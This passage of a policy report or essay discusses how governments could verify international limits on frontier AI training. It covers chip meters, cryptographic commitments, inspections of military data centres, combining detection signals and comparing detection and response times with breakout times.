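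Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If chipmakers started in January 2027, enough chips would have meters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By mid-2032, if methods kept improving threefold a year, fewer than 100 chips could complete the equivalent of today's forbidden run within a year. A meter in every chip would still help then, because it would work in a cluster of any size. But older chips without meters would be a serious problem. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing just four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

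In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues favour separate devices because manufacturers can attach them to existing chips. They think a focused effort might design and install some of them in as little as several months. That seems optimistic for a whole country. Baker and colleagues point out that precise accounting may require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Using one device per rack would be quicker but would produce larger errors.

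### Confirming it without exposing secrets

No company would hand its model weights and training data to a rival's inspectors, so inspectors need a way to check the company's work without being able to copy the weights or data.

Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a data centre that both sides build, guard and inspect together. The process would work like this:

1. While a model trains, the developer's hardware computes short codes from the data, program and weights. Changing any of them would change the code, but nobody can reconstruct the originals from it. Cryptographers call such a code a commitment.
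2. The developer gives the codes to the inspectors and keeps the originals.
3. Later, the developer brings the originals to the joint data centre, which computes the codes again. If they match, these are the data, program and weights that it committed to earlier.
4. The joint data centre repeats part of the training or tests the model, and then reports only whether it broke the rules.

The codes prove that the developer hasn't swapped the files since, but not that it declared all its work, so power accounting is still necessary. The inspectors' tests could also be designed to extract secrets, but a result limited to pass or fail can reveal little.

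Another technology, confidential computing, lets a chip work on encrypted information using only a program that both sides have approved. Some AI chips already have it, and UK AISI has tried it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Ansari warns that the versions he reviewed couldn't protect work spread over several AI chips, while frontier training uses thousands.

These features are also not secure enough to stop a determined government. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these and related security features. For a treaty, it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later. The IAEA relies on seals and cameras in the same way.

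The nuclear treaties also offer a precedent for a test that gives a narrow answer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes one used under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart with a device that measured the neutrons coming from the warheads.

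AI inspectors have no equivalent of the neutron reading. They may one day be able to prove how much computing went into a model, but no measurement can show conclusively that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Rules about chips and training runs will therefore be easier to verify than rules about what models can do.

**Military secrecy.** Armed forces will resist verification most strongly. If a military data centre also holds targeting plans, even a perfect test of its AI would require the military to let foreigners near the building. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment so they can admit inspectors later. They also suggest studying movable data centres, which inspectors would examine and seal before the military takes them to a secret location.

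A cruder solution is to exempt some military chips but cap their number. If each side could hide 2,000 chips, those chips would need about 20 years to complete the run in the example at today's efficiency, but only a little over two years with methods nine times as efficient, so the cap would have to shrink along with the other thresholds. It would also require a good registry, because otherwise a government could claim that any hidden chip was exempt.

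Harack and colleagues think that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expect that even five years would allow only limited verification. Drones, for example, are hard to inspect because they move around and their software is a military secret.

### Research on small clusters

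A ban on research would be harder to verify than a limit on large training runs. Researchers can test many ideas on clusters far too small to detect by satellite, and a successful idea may fit on a page. But these ideas make a fixed compute threshold less effective every year, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses this problem and acknowledges that research on verification could help evaders. The most obvious approach is to monitor researchers. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 of them, so inspectors could interview them regularly and notice when a group disappears from public work. But this would mean monitoring individuals because of what they know, and it would miss talented people whom nobody had listed.

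A project that automates its research by replacing 1,000 researchers with AI systems has fewer people who might talk, but it needs many chips to run those systems. Inspectors who account for all the computing work at large sites could notice it, but only while the AI systems need a lot of computing power.

For now, governments could verify a ban on the largest experiments but not on research in general. An agreement that needs to stop methods from improving would therefore rely on the limit that governments are least able to verify.

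### Combining the signals

None of the methods for finding a hidden cluster is reliable enough alone, but several weak ones can add up. Suppose satellites, power records, the chip registry, intelligence and whistleblowers each have a 30 percent chance of exposing it. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7^5 = 83 percent.

In the earlier prisoner's-dilemma example, with a 30 percent risk of disaster, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of early detection reached 71 percent. Five independent signals would be enough if they worked early.

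The signals are unlikely to be fully independent, because a careful government would be harder to catch by every method. Suppose half of all cheats are careless, so that each signal has a 50 percent chance of catching them, and half are careful, with a 10 percent chance. Each signal still catches 30 percent of cheats on average, but the five together catch only 69 percent, just below the 71 percent needed. They have a 41 percent chance of catching a careful cheat. If all five signals always succeeded or failed together, they would catch only 30 percent of cheats, the same as one signal.

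More signals also bring more false alarms. If each signal wrongly points to a site 5 percent of the time, five independent signals produce at least one false alarm 23 percent of the time. Acting only when two signals agree reduces this to 2 percent, but also lowers the chance of catching a real cluster from 83 to 47 percent. A better rule would let one signal trigger a question or a visit but require more evidence before any penalty.

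The calculation also covers only one way of cheating. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors have an 83 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster but only a 30 percent chance of noticing banned work at a declared site, the overall chance of catching a cheater is roughly 30 percent. A sixth way of looking for hidden clusters would then add almost nothing to that chance.

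### Whether the checks are fast enough

As with sabotage, a warning has to come early enough to act on. The test of an adequate system is

detection time + response time < breakout time.

The IAEA plans its inspections in a similar way. Its traditional goal is to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a country could turn either into a bomb quickly. The goal is three months for material in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Krawec (2026) goes through the agency's methods one at a time in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* to see what an AI inspectorate could learn from them. Unlike uranium, an AI chip becomes more useful as AI methods improve, so an AI inspectorate would have to keep shortening its deadlines.

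The table applies the test to the run in the example. The breakout times follow from the figures above, but the detection and response times are invented.

| Way of cheating | Breakout time | Detection | Response | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, built now | 27 months | 12 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, built now | 4.8 months | 1 month | 3 months | 0.8 months |
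| Hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, built in two years | 5.3 months | 12 months | 3 months | −9.7 months |
| Open withdrawal with a million declared chips | 0.5 months | None | 3 months | −2.5 months |

Large clusters leave inspectors little time to act but are easy to detect, while those small enough to be hard to detect are currently slow. Within two years, a cluster of 10,000 chips could finish its work before anyone acted. A government could therefore benefit from setting aside 10,000 chips for later even if it has no immediate use for them, which is a good reason to trace existing chips early.

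Response time matters as much as how quickly cheating is detected. An inspectorate that needs permission from a council where the suspect has a veto could lose months after the first warning. Cutting the response time from three months to one would gain as much time as detecting the cheating two months earlier, and would require new rules but no new technology.

The last row differs from the others because a country that expels the inspectors and uses all its declared chips doesn't need to hide anything. In practice, a run on a million chips would take longer than two weeks because such large clusters are hard to coordinate, but it could still finish before sanctions had any effect.

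The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with this danger by reducing the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, which lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. To get the same result for the run in the example, each country would have to keep fewer than 40,000 working chips. That isn't realistic when companies use millions of them to serve customers.

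The best protection against an open withdrawal is probably that the other side can also resume development immediately. This reassures the United States more than China. If the United States had 11 times as much computing power, it could complete in about three and a half days a run that took China about 38 days. China would want either a limit on how many American chips could work together or enough warning to respond. Inspectors stationed permanently at the largest sites could provide that warning.

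Two governments can start testing verification methods before they agree on any limits. Each could let the other's engineers install meters at one commercial data centre and try to detect a practice violation there. They would learn how large the errors are, how long detection takes and what the inspectors can see that they shouldn't. The governments could then judge which limits they could verify and how much time the checks would leave for a response.
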